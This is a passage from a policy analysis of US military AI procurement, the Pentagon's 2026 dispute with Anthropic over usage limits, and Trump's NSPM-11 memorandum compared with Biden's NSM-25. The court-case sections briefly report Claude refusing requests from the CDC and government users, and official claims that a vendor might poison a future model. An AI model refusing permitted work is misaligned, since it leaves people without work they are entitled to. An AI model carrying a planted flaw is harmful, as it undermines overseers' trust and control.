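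By then, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their standard AI platform, which left less room for Ask Sage, a company that resold access to many models. BigBear, a defense contractor, had bought Ask Sage only weeks before GenAI.mil launched, in what was apparently BigBear's largest acquisition. The Pentagon's decision therefore increased demand and also moved some existing demand from Ask Sage to the developers whose models were on the new platform.

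It is unclear whether the Pentagon paid for Gemini through the July award, GSA's offer or some other contract. Hegseth's instruction is the clearest case in 2025 of an order that led people to use frontier AI. He named the product and told everyone in his department to use it, which neither Biden nor Trump had done in any directive to agencies.

### Where the awards came from

The published Action Plan cannot have caused the Pentagon's awards, because the last three came nine days before it. On June 17, an official in the Chief Digital and AI Office had already told DefenseScoop that the office would announce partnerships with other frontier companies "in the coming weeks", so it must have been close to choosing them by then.

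The Pentagon made the awards through other transaction agreements, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not cover. The procurement tasks in Biden's NSM-25, issued 235 days before the OpenAI award, concerned that regulation, so the Pentagon could sign the awards whether or not anyone had completed those tasks. The office that made the July awards attributed them to its own "organic acquisition authority".

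Hegseth and Trump's instructions in spring 2025 to prefer other transaction agreements are a somewhat better match. They may have made officials more comfortable using the agreements for frontier AI. But the instructions concerned only how to buy, and the Pentagon already used such agreements heavily before Trump returned to office.

The awards most likely originated with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the same office had launched in December 2024 with $35 million for four frontier AI pilots. Officials divided the cell's projects into "warfighting" and "enterprise management", and the 2025 notices divide the work the same way. The awards used research money from fiscal year 2025, one of the two years that funded the cell, and the $8 million obligated would fit easily within the pilot budget. DefenseScoop used the cell's list of uses to explain what OpenAI might do. This evidence does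 not prove that the cell's budget paid for the awards, but it is stronger than any evidence offered that they came from a presidential directive.

Officials did not cite a directive either. In the July announcement, CDAO credited the department's "commercial-first approach" and did not mention NSM-25 or any of Trump's orders. The omission of Biden's memorandum is easy to explain under Trump, but the omission of Trump's own orders is more significant, because an office worried about its future had good reason to claim it was carrying them out.

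The near-free offers, by contrast, came through OneGov, a program GSA had created in response to a Trump order on federal purchasing. OpenAI announced the first offer two weeks after the Action Plan and wrote in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) that it "delivers on a core pillar" of the administration's agenda. GSA also cited the plan when it announced Google's offer. This is what one would expect if Trump's directives had influenced the companies.

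The directives still left no comparable frontier developer unaffected. But Anthropic's offer allows a partial comparison, because the company offered Congress and the courts, which Trump could not order to adopt AI, the same $1 price as agencies under his authority. Anthropic may simply have wanted to please lawmakers and gain users, and those motives would apply to executive agencies too.

### Whether the directives created the market

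The argument that the directives led to the awards begins with the sequence of events. In October 2024, Biden told agencies to clear the way for frontier models. Within seven weeks the Pentagon had set aside money for frontier pilots, and within nine months it had agreements with four developers. Trump removed Biden's civilian rules, pushed agencies toward commercial products and told them to move quickly. OpenAI and xAI responded by setting up government businesses. On this account, no single directive had to mention the awards, because the directives together persuaded officials that buying was safe and companies that selling was worthwhile. The argument's weakness is that it could explain almost any purchase in those months.

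More direct evidence indicates that the Pentagon was formalizing purchases it had already begun. Fortune had counted 83 Pentagon contracts for generative AI by October 2024. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that the government had cleared Microsoft's OpenAI services for the highest level of classified work months before OpenAI's own award. Anthropic said in July 2025 that its first federal deployments, in national security, had begun more than a year earlier, and its complaint dates its preparations for government work to 2023. Google Cloud said the award extended a long-standing relationship with the Pentagon. The awards mainly gave the Pentagon direct contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose products or services the military had already been using.

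Denford and colleagues concluded that growth in federal AI contracts strongly supports the Action Plan's aim of accelerating innovation. But their figures begin 22 months before the plan was published, so they cannot establish that the plan caused the growth. Determining its effect would require knowing how much the Pentagon committed to frontier models each month, including purchases through contractors such as Palantir and Microsoft. Those purchases are often buried in larger software contracts, and some are classified.

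The Pentagon's agreements with the four companies in the summer of 2025 committed only about $8 million, too little to suggest that directives had created a large new market for them. The companies mostly gained access: a direct relationship with the Pentagon, a possible route to production contracts, and use of their software by civil servants. To gain this access, they offered the software nearly free for a year or more, which suggests that they expected the demand to last.

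## The Pentagon's 2026 contract terms and the dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, one of the four developers with direct Pentagon agreements, had always limited what the military could do with its models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to stop accepting such limits. Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits, and by early March the government had tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor.

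### Hegseth's terms for suppliers

Hegseth set out his terms in the Department of War's AI strategy, a six-page memo to senior officials and commanders dated January 9, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), it was one of three coordinated memos that day. Most of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth launched seven showcase projects, with first demonstrations due within six months, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also gave three instructions about what the department should buy:

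| Term | Deadline | Responsible official |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon can deploy a supplier's latest models within 30 days of public release; "a primary procurement criterion" | None given | Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Benchmarks for "model objectivity", also a primary procurement criterion | 90 days (April 9, 2026) | Chief Digital and AI Office |
| "Any lawful use" language in any contract for AI services | 180 days (July 8, 2026) | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |

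The 30-day term favors developers that can quickly prepare a new model for government networks. It is demanding, given how slow OpenAI had found the government's security reviews. A supplier can't meet it alone, because officials have to test and approve each new model. Hegseth accepted the risks of haste, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't reliably do what people intend.

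The objectivity term builds on Trump's order against "woke AI". But Hegseth left out OMB's exemption for national security systems, so the term would apply to a targeting aid as well as an office chatbot. He did not say what the benchmarks should measure.

The "any lawful use" clause most directly affects suppliers' own policies. If a developer's terms forbid using its model to select and attack targets without a person's approval, the developer can no longer enforce that rule against the Pentagon, and only the limits in the law remain. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in a departmental directive, which the secretary can rewrite. The government could therefore loosen the limit without the developer's consent, which it previously needed.

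Hegseth gave the acquisition under secretary the job of adding the clause to contracts. Defense One (2026) incorrectly reported that the under secretary for research and engineering would do it, though that official, Emil Michael, was by then negotiating the same language with Anthropic.

In NSM-25, OMB's rules and the AI Action Plan, the White House had mostly told officials to make AI easier to buy, and a company that chose not to take part lost only some sales. In December, OMB had treated a vendor's acceptable use policy as a document for agencies to collect. Four weeks later, Hegseth told officials to treat restrictions in such policies as a reason not to buy.

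He could also offer suppliers more than the earlier directives had. He could draw on money Congress had already provided in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", and he wanted leading models available to all the department's staff at every classification level. But he tied future funding mainly to measures of use and impact, and required modular systems whose parts the Pentagon can replace quickly. A supplier that met his terms could grow fast, but the modular design would also make it easier to drop.

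### From negotiation to ultimatum

Some of Trump's advisers were already hostile to Anthropic before the memo. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company on X of stoking fear to win regulation that would benefit it. The contract dispute, which was separate from this quarrel over AI laws, began the same fall.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contract dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not contest. When Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials said the company must drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The Pentagon therefore made this demand of Anthropic before Hegseth made it general policy.

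Anthropic had already loosened its terms considerably. In 2024, it made exceptions for government agencies but still prohibited malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. In the GenAI.mil talks, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

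Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December 4 to March 4. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Amodei wrote on January 15 that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not "second-guessing" the military. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

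An Anthropic executive's remark to a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation also added to the mistrust. Michael took the remark as questioning whether the use was proper. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, news outlets began reporting on the talks, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

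Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military, to get Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

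### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, though departments like the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant military contractors could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

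Civilian agencies complied within days. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, the Treasury and State departments cut off access, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. Hegseth invoked section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41. The first, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The second comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security. The government normally applies the label to companies from adversaries such as China, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the written determination under section 4713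 until March 19, ten days after it sued.

Michael explained the Pentagon's reasoning in a four-page memo on March 2, the first business day after the posts. He called Anthropic "hostile" and the risk unacceptable. Yet on the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the laws send challenges to different courts.

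| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three appeals judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders of February 27; the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: declined to block the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

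Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also the negotiator.

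The government changed its account of the danger during the case. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot change or shut off a model running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users ask it. Officials then cited the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before use, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the problem.

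The judge ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

The appeals judges were more deferential from the start. In April, the military was using AI tools in a conflict with Iran, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

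Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

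The rulings differ partly because they concern different laws, but the judges also viewed similar facts differently. In its California briefs, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An appeals judge could reasonably be more worried, since a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks may train the next one to refuse others.

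The dispute was unresolved in late 2026. The Pentagon had reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the panel had relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) called a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In California, the government was expected to appeal the order blocking the blacklist, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). If both rulings stand, the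 Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the government cannot enforce Trump's ban at other agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

### The government's case

The government's argument begins with who is responsible for a war. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws, and an officer who breaks them can face a court-martial. Anthropic's executives are not elected and do not answer to the public if a mission fails. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks.

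Commanders also need tools they can depend on. Suppose a ship's crew uses a model to help defend against missiles, and an officer wants to let the system fire without approving each shot. Whether that counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" is debatable, and the crew has no time to ask the vendor. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, this is the kind of call Anthropic had in mind. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

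Officials also considered the limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both subjects. If one supplier could write its own exceptions, others could ask for different ones, and officers would have to remember what they may use each model for.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first argument, which Amodei made to the Pentagon, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Language models sometimes make confident mistakes, and when a weapon acts without human approval, nobody can catch a mistake before it kills someone. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for a particular use has good reason to forbid that use, even if it is legal.

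Anthropic argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans that it never had the staff to read. A model could combine them into a profile of each person without any change in the law, so a promise to act lawfully protects people less than it used to. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

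Anthropic also relied on freedom of contract. The Pentagon had used Claude under these limits for about two years, given the company a top secret facility clearance and praised the product. Anthropic argued that if the Pentagon now wanted different terms, it could buy from someone else. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made this point to the appeals court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that if it lost, every contractor whose views the government dislikes would be at risk.

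### Where the arguments meet

The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether the Pentagon may insist on "any lawful use". Anthropic's lawyer and Judge Lin both accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but objected to it also punishing the company. The argument from elected authority strongly supports letting officials choose their suppliers, but it is a weak reason to stop a boot maker from using Claude for its accounts.

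The argument about dependable tools could justify keeping Claude out of weapons and command systems, but it is harder to reconcile with the government's later conduct. In April 2026, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it.

Anthropic's contractual limits would also have been hard to enforce, because the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and so might not notice a breach. The ban on mass surveillance would have relied largely on officials' good faith, much as a promise to obey the law does. But the ban would have given a cautious official another reason to refuse such surveillance, and it would have stayed in place if the government's policies changed.

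If law and policy really did rule out both uses, the Pentagon could have accepted Anthropic's limits and lost little. Its extensive efforts to remove them suggest that officials either wanted to keep the uses available or strongly objected in principle to a vendor restricting them. Hegseth's statements about vendors holding a "veto" fit the second explanation but do not rule out the first.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

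OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's demand, according to the Journal. OpenAI struck a new deal to supply its technology after the dispute, as JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted. OpenAI announced the deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

OpenAI seems to have kept some protections. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI. OpenAI also kept the weapons ban in its general usage policies, but the ban may not restrict the Pentagon, because a negotiated contract can depart from a company's general policy, as Anthropic's did.

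xAI apparently accepted the demand without a public dispute. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, described plans to use its Grok models on both classified and unclassified networks, which Hegseth announced at SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies.

Google probably accepted terms similar to the "all lawful uses" terms that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic for GenAI.mil, but the evidence is indirect. Google's Gemini was the first model on that platform, and Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

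### The dispute as evidence of political pressure

Political pressure on AI companies in 2024 and 2025 is hard to separate from ordinary commercial interest. The 2026 dispute allows a better comparison because several developers with Pentagon agreements faced much the same demand and responded differently. OpenAI and xAI accepted, Anthropic refused, and the government penalized only Anthropic.

The possible losses were far larger than the Pentagon contract, under which the government had committed about $2 million. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Refusing the Pentagon's terms could also threaten civilian business. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract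 replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic survived its refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The government told Judge Lin that the company was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen. She replied that this was because her injunction had suspended the penalties. A company that expected less help from the courts might have given in.

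The lesson for other suppliers depends on which court was right about the government's motive. If Lin was right that the government was punishing public criticism, a supplier could perhaps have refused quietly and lost only the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's view, refusing an important term can be enough to make an American company a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors uncertain. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

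The competitors' choices are weak evidence of their motives. OpenAI had been seeking defense work since 2024, and Anthropic's exclusion created an opening for it, so OpenAI might have accepted the Pentagon's terms without any threat. xAI and Google also had commercial reasons to agree.

The penalties came too late to explain why companies moved toward defense in 2024 and 2025. The court record contains no mention of a possible supply chain designation for Anthropic before early 2026, and all the leading developers had changed their policies by then. Officials also appear to have been more accommodating in 2024 and 2025. They bought Claude with its limits in place under both Biden and Trump, and the Pentagon did not require Anthropic to drop those limits when it made its July 2025 award.

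Executives may still have worried before then about losing officials' goodwill, even if no one threatened them. Court records from 2026 would not show this, but the executives' emails and board papers from 2024 might. The dispute is better evidence of what a supplier could lose by keeping its own terms once the military relied on its product. A developer that had never sold to the Pentagon would have had no defense contracts to lose.

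## The June 2026 memorandum compared with the 2024 memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, three months after the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk. The published text mentions no company, but the memorandum applies some of the demands Hegseth made of the Pentagon's suppliers in January to every national security agency. It also rescinds NSM-25, nineteen months after Biden signed it, though it keeps more of Biden's policy than the rescission suggests.

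### What Trump ordered

Trump's memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under adaptation, agencies should start with commercial or open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, but may customize a system or build their own if security or the mission rules out a commercial one.

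Assurance concerns whether a system works and stays available. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, terms that Trump defined. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, while a robust one keeps performing outside the conditions it was meant for. For example, a model that finds trucks in desert drone footage is reliable if it does so consistently, and robust if it can still find them in snow. A system is steerable if its internal behavior can be shaped toward chosen objectives, and controllable if it can be monitored and corrected.

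On accountability, Trump's June 2026 memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for how their people use AI. They must respect the Constitution and privacy law. They may not use AI for censorship or for illegal or unauthorized surveillance, and they may not build ideological bias into it. The rule on ideological bias applies a version of the principle behind OMB's "woke AI" rules to national security systems, which OMB had exempted in December 2025.

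Trump gave the Pentagon, ODNI and other agencies with intelligence units 120 days to update their procurement processes so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. He wanted to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff. Agencies can update their processes without waiting for the council that was to receive Biden's procurement recommendations, but they still cannot rewrite the government-wide regulation. Neither Trump nor Biden told agencies how much to buy.

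Most of the other orders concern resources and people. Officials had to plan secure computing facilities and a test range for national security AI, set up joint exchanges of data and models, write a training curriculum and start recruiting a reserve of outside AI specialists. They also had to work with willing companies to protect advanced models from theft. Trump singled out malicious *distillation*, in which someone trains a rival model on a stronger model's answers.

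### What suppliers may no longer do

The most important new clause falls under assurance. It requires agencies to use contract terms or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that missions depend on.

In the original wording, the words about knowledge and approval come directly after "materially modify", and it is unclear how much of the list they cover. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, applies them to disabling and degrading as well in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. If the words cover the whole list, a supplier could still prohibit some uses in a contract, because the government would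 have approved the prohibition by signing. If they cover only modifications, the prohibition itself might count as a forbidden way to "prevent use". Trump's memorandum does not repeat Hegseth's phrase "any lawful use", so it does not settle the matter on its own.

The clause is easier to meet if a model runs on the Pentagon's own computers, because the developer may then have no way to switch it off. If the model runs in the developer's cloud, the developer can block an account or replace the model overnight, so the agency would need either a contractual promise not to do so or its own copy. Commercial developers also update their models often, so an agency that has to approve every material change will get some improvements late, even though Trump also wants the newest models without delay.

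Refusals are an even harder case. If a developer trains a model to decline certain requests and it declines a lawful one, the user could say that the developer has prevented use. But the same training may stop the model from giving dangerous advice, so an agency might not want to remove it.

In section 3(b), Trump told officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The order also covers subcontracts, so a large contractor that builds its product on another company's model could lose that work because of that company's conduct. Officials can terminate a contract for default, if the supplier broke it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. If a contract allowed the company's restrictions, officials would find it hard to claim default and would probably have to terminate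 for convenience.

Trump did not say how many incidents make a pattern, set a date for the terminations or give companies a way to answer the accusation. The pillars are mostly instructions to agencies, so it is also hard to tell what a company would have to do to be inconsistent with them. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessments describes the clause as ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. That is its most obvious application, but the wording is broad enough that an official could plausibly use it against a company whose models seem ideologically biased, or one that keeps changing its models without notice.

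Under the 2026 memorandum, an agency head can keep a disfavored supplier by granting a waiver for up to a year. Acceptable reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing information about threats. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Under the 2024 framework, waivers let agencies skip safeguards such as bias checks, and an agency's chief AI officer, who is less senior than its head, could grant them.

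Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advised AI providers to watch how officials turn the pillars into contract requirements. Until officials do so, providers cannot know exactly what they will have to promise.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the White House text of NSM-25, together with its framework, to NSPM-11.

| Subject | NSM-25 (Biden, 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, 2026) | Continuity or break |
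|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for urgency | Without "responsible speed", the country could lose ground to competitors | Competitors are already deploying AI, and earlier bureaucracy slowed adoption | Mostly continuity |
| Speed of access | Procurement recommendations in 210 days; faster approvals, with no deadline | New procurement processes in 120 days; frontier models "without delay" | Same aim, firmer order |
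| Vendor diversity | A wide range of AI systems and a competitive market | Several vendors, large and small, plus open-source AI | Continuity |
| Sharing between agencies | Joint purchasing and shared access | Shared systems; joint data and model exchanges | Continuity |
| Testing for agencies' own use | Agencies test, under the framework | Agencies test, with standard methods from the NSA and ODNI | Continuity, with more central direction |
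| Testing for public dangers | Voluntary tests by the AI Safety Institute; classified tests elsewhere | Not covered | Break |
| Prohibited uses | Nine, listed in the framework | No list; general bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Break |
| Civil liberties | Legal duties plus bias checks, privacy officials and whistleblower protections | Legal duties | Same principle, fewer procedures |
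| Supplier limits | Nothing to stop suppliers restricting uses | No power to disable systems or change them secretly; termination for a "pattern of conduct" | Break |
| Accountability | Human chain of command, chief AI officers, governance boards and yearly reports | Human chain of command | Same principle, less machinery |
| International norms | A State Department strategy to promote shared norms | A State Department strategy to share findings about foreign AI threats | Break |
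| Money | Subject to appropriations | Subject to appropriations | Continuity |

The two presidents agreed most on procurement. Both wanted commercial models, competition among suppliers and tools that several agencies can share. Trump complained that earlier administrations had "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors", but Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, did not tell agencies to depend on one vendor and asked for rules that would let inexperienced companies compete.

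The two memoranda also used similar language about industry. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) highlighted Trump's order to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies. This wording is stronger than Biden's request for ongoing engagement, but an official could follow either in much the same way.

The memorandums differed more on international norms. Biden gave the State Department 120 days to produce a strategy for responsible military AI that covered allies, competitors and bodies such as the United Nations. He also asked the Pentagon to study developing AI jointly with selected allies. Trump told ODNI to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department to plan how to share the results with allies. His memorandum contained nothing about agreeing on rules with rivals, though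 it did not prevent officials from negotiating them.

### Summaries that overstate the change

Under section 3.3(d) of NSM-25, agencies were already responsible for evaluating AI for their own national security use. The AI Safety Institute's tests covered dangers such as help with biological weapons. Nguyen was therefore only partly right to write that Biden had routed the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body and that Trump's approach "brings testing in-house".

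Trump asked the NSA and ODNI for standard testing methods, whereas Biden had mainly asked departments to harmonize their own. Trump also left the Commerce Department, which houses the institute's successor, off NSPM-11's list of addressees. Three days before the memorandum, he had signed a separate order on voluntary model testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) discusses alongside it. The government had therefore not given up testing models for public dangers, though NSPM-11 alone might suggest that it had.

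The introduction to the Council on Foreign Relations assessments also contrasts accountability within the military chain of command with accountability to "external regulators". Biden had not given outside regulators authority over military AI either. He too wanted military AI to stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and critics of the 2024 framework complained that agencies oversaw themselves. The checks Trump removed were internal, such as the inventory of high-impact uses that went to the national security adviser.

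Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". This phrasing describes the loss of the framework fairly well, but it misdescribes NSM-25. In that memorandum, Biden put the orders on adoption before those on risk and warned against moving too slowly.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had predicted in 2024 that the work would survive a change of president, found "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. The table supports his view on procurement and the principle of human responsibility, but much less so on prohibited uses and suppliers, where Trump either removed Biden's rules or added new ones.

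### What is left of the nine prohibitions

On June 5, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance," effective immediately. He did not define "associated guidance," but the phrase must include the 2024 framework, which NSM-25 had called for by name. The framework's nine prohibitions therefore lost their presidential authority, though some had support elsewhere.

| Use prohibited in 2024 | What remained after June 5, 2026 |
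|---|---|
| Targeting people solely for exercising legal rights | The Constitution, which NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect |
| Unlawfully suppressing speech or the right to a lawyer | The Constitution, and the ban on censorship in NSPM-11 |
| Unlawful discrimination | The Constitution and civil rights law |
| Inferring people's emotions without a justified reason | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Inferring traits such as religion solely from biometrics | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
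| Estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight | The general testing requirement in NSPM-11 |
| Making the final decision on immigration status | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI without a warning | No equivalent in NSPM-11 |
| Removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions | A statement of policy by Congress, narrower than the ban |

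The loss of the framework's bans has little effect on unlawful conduct, which is still unlawful, but a larger effect on things an agency might otherwise be able to do legally. For example, a border agency's lawyers might once have advised that the framework prohibited an AI system from making final decisions on visas. They would now have to look for an objection in immigration law or departmental rules.

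NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress attached no penalty, and the statement is narrower than the framework's ban, which also covered the steps that inform a president's decision. An AI system that assessed incoming missiles with no human checking its work would have breached the framework but might be consistent with the act. These differences do not show that the Pentagon changed how it handles nuclear weapons. Its procedures are mostly secret, and the new memorandum's classified annex may cover the subject.

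All nine prohibitions may have survived for a while at intelligence agencies, because ODNI had issued a directive in January 2025 that required those agencies to follow at least the framework's restrictions. In section 3(e) of NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to update their policies after the new guidance came out, which suggests that existing policies stayed in place until then. But ODNI's directive might have been "associated guidance", and it relied on a framework that no longer existed. A cautious agency lawyer would probably have kept following the old restrictions, though there was a respectable argument for dropping them.

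### The case for the new memorandum

Nguyen argues for NSPM-11 on the grounds that the government runs much of its national security work on AI infrastructure it does not own and could not build itself. He concludes that it needs ways to trust the technology and some leverage over its suppliers. He thinks Trump provided the leverage through attractive contracts, help with security, several competing vendors and the threat of termination.

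The concern about supply is reasonable whatever one thinks of the dispute with Anthropic. A company may go bankrupt, sell itself to a foreign owner or withdraw an old model because few commercial customers use it. If an Army logistics office has built its planning around the company's model, it could lose the tool in the middle of an operation. A contract that gives the office a copy of the model would reduce this risk, as would an alternative from a second vendor. Faster purchasing also helps, since an analyst who has a better model at home than at work will find it hard to stay ahead of an adversary.

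Horowitz approved of the emphasis on human responsibility, which experts from both parties have supported for years. He also called the order to update the autonomous weapons directive sensible, given how quickly the technology was changing.

The threat of termination works against the aim of having several vendors. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so an agency that excludes one loses much of its choice and leaves the others with less competition. Horowitz asked how the country benefits from losing "the talent and technology" of a leading AI company. Waivers can reduce the effect, but a supplier that depends on a yearly waiver has little reason to invest in a classified version of its product.

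### The case against it

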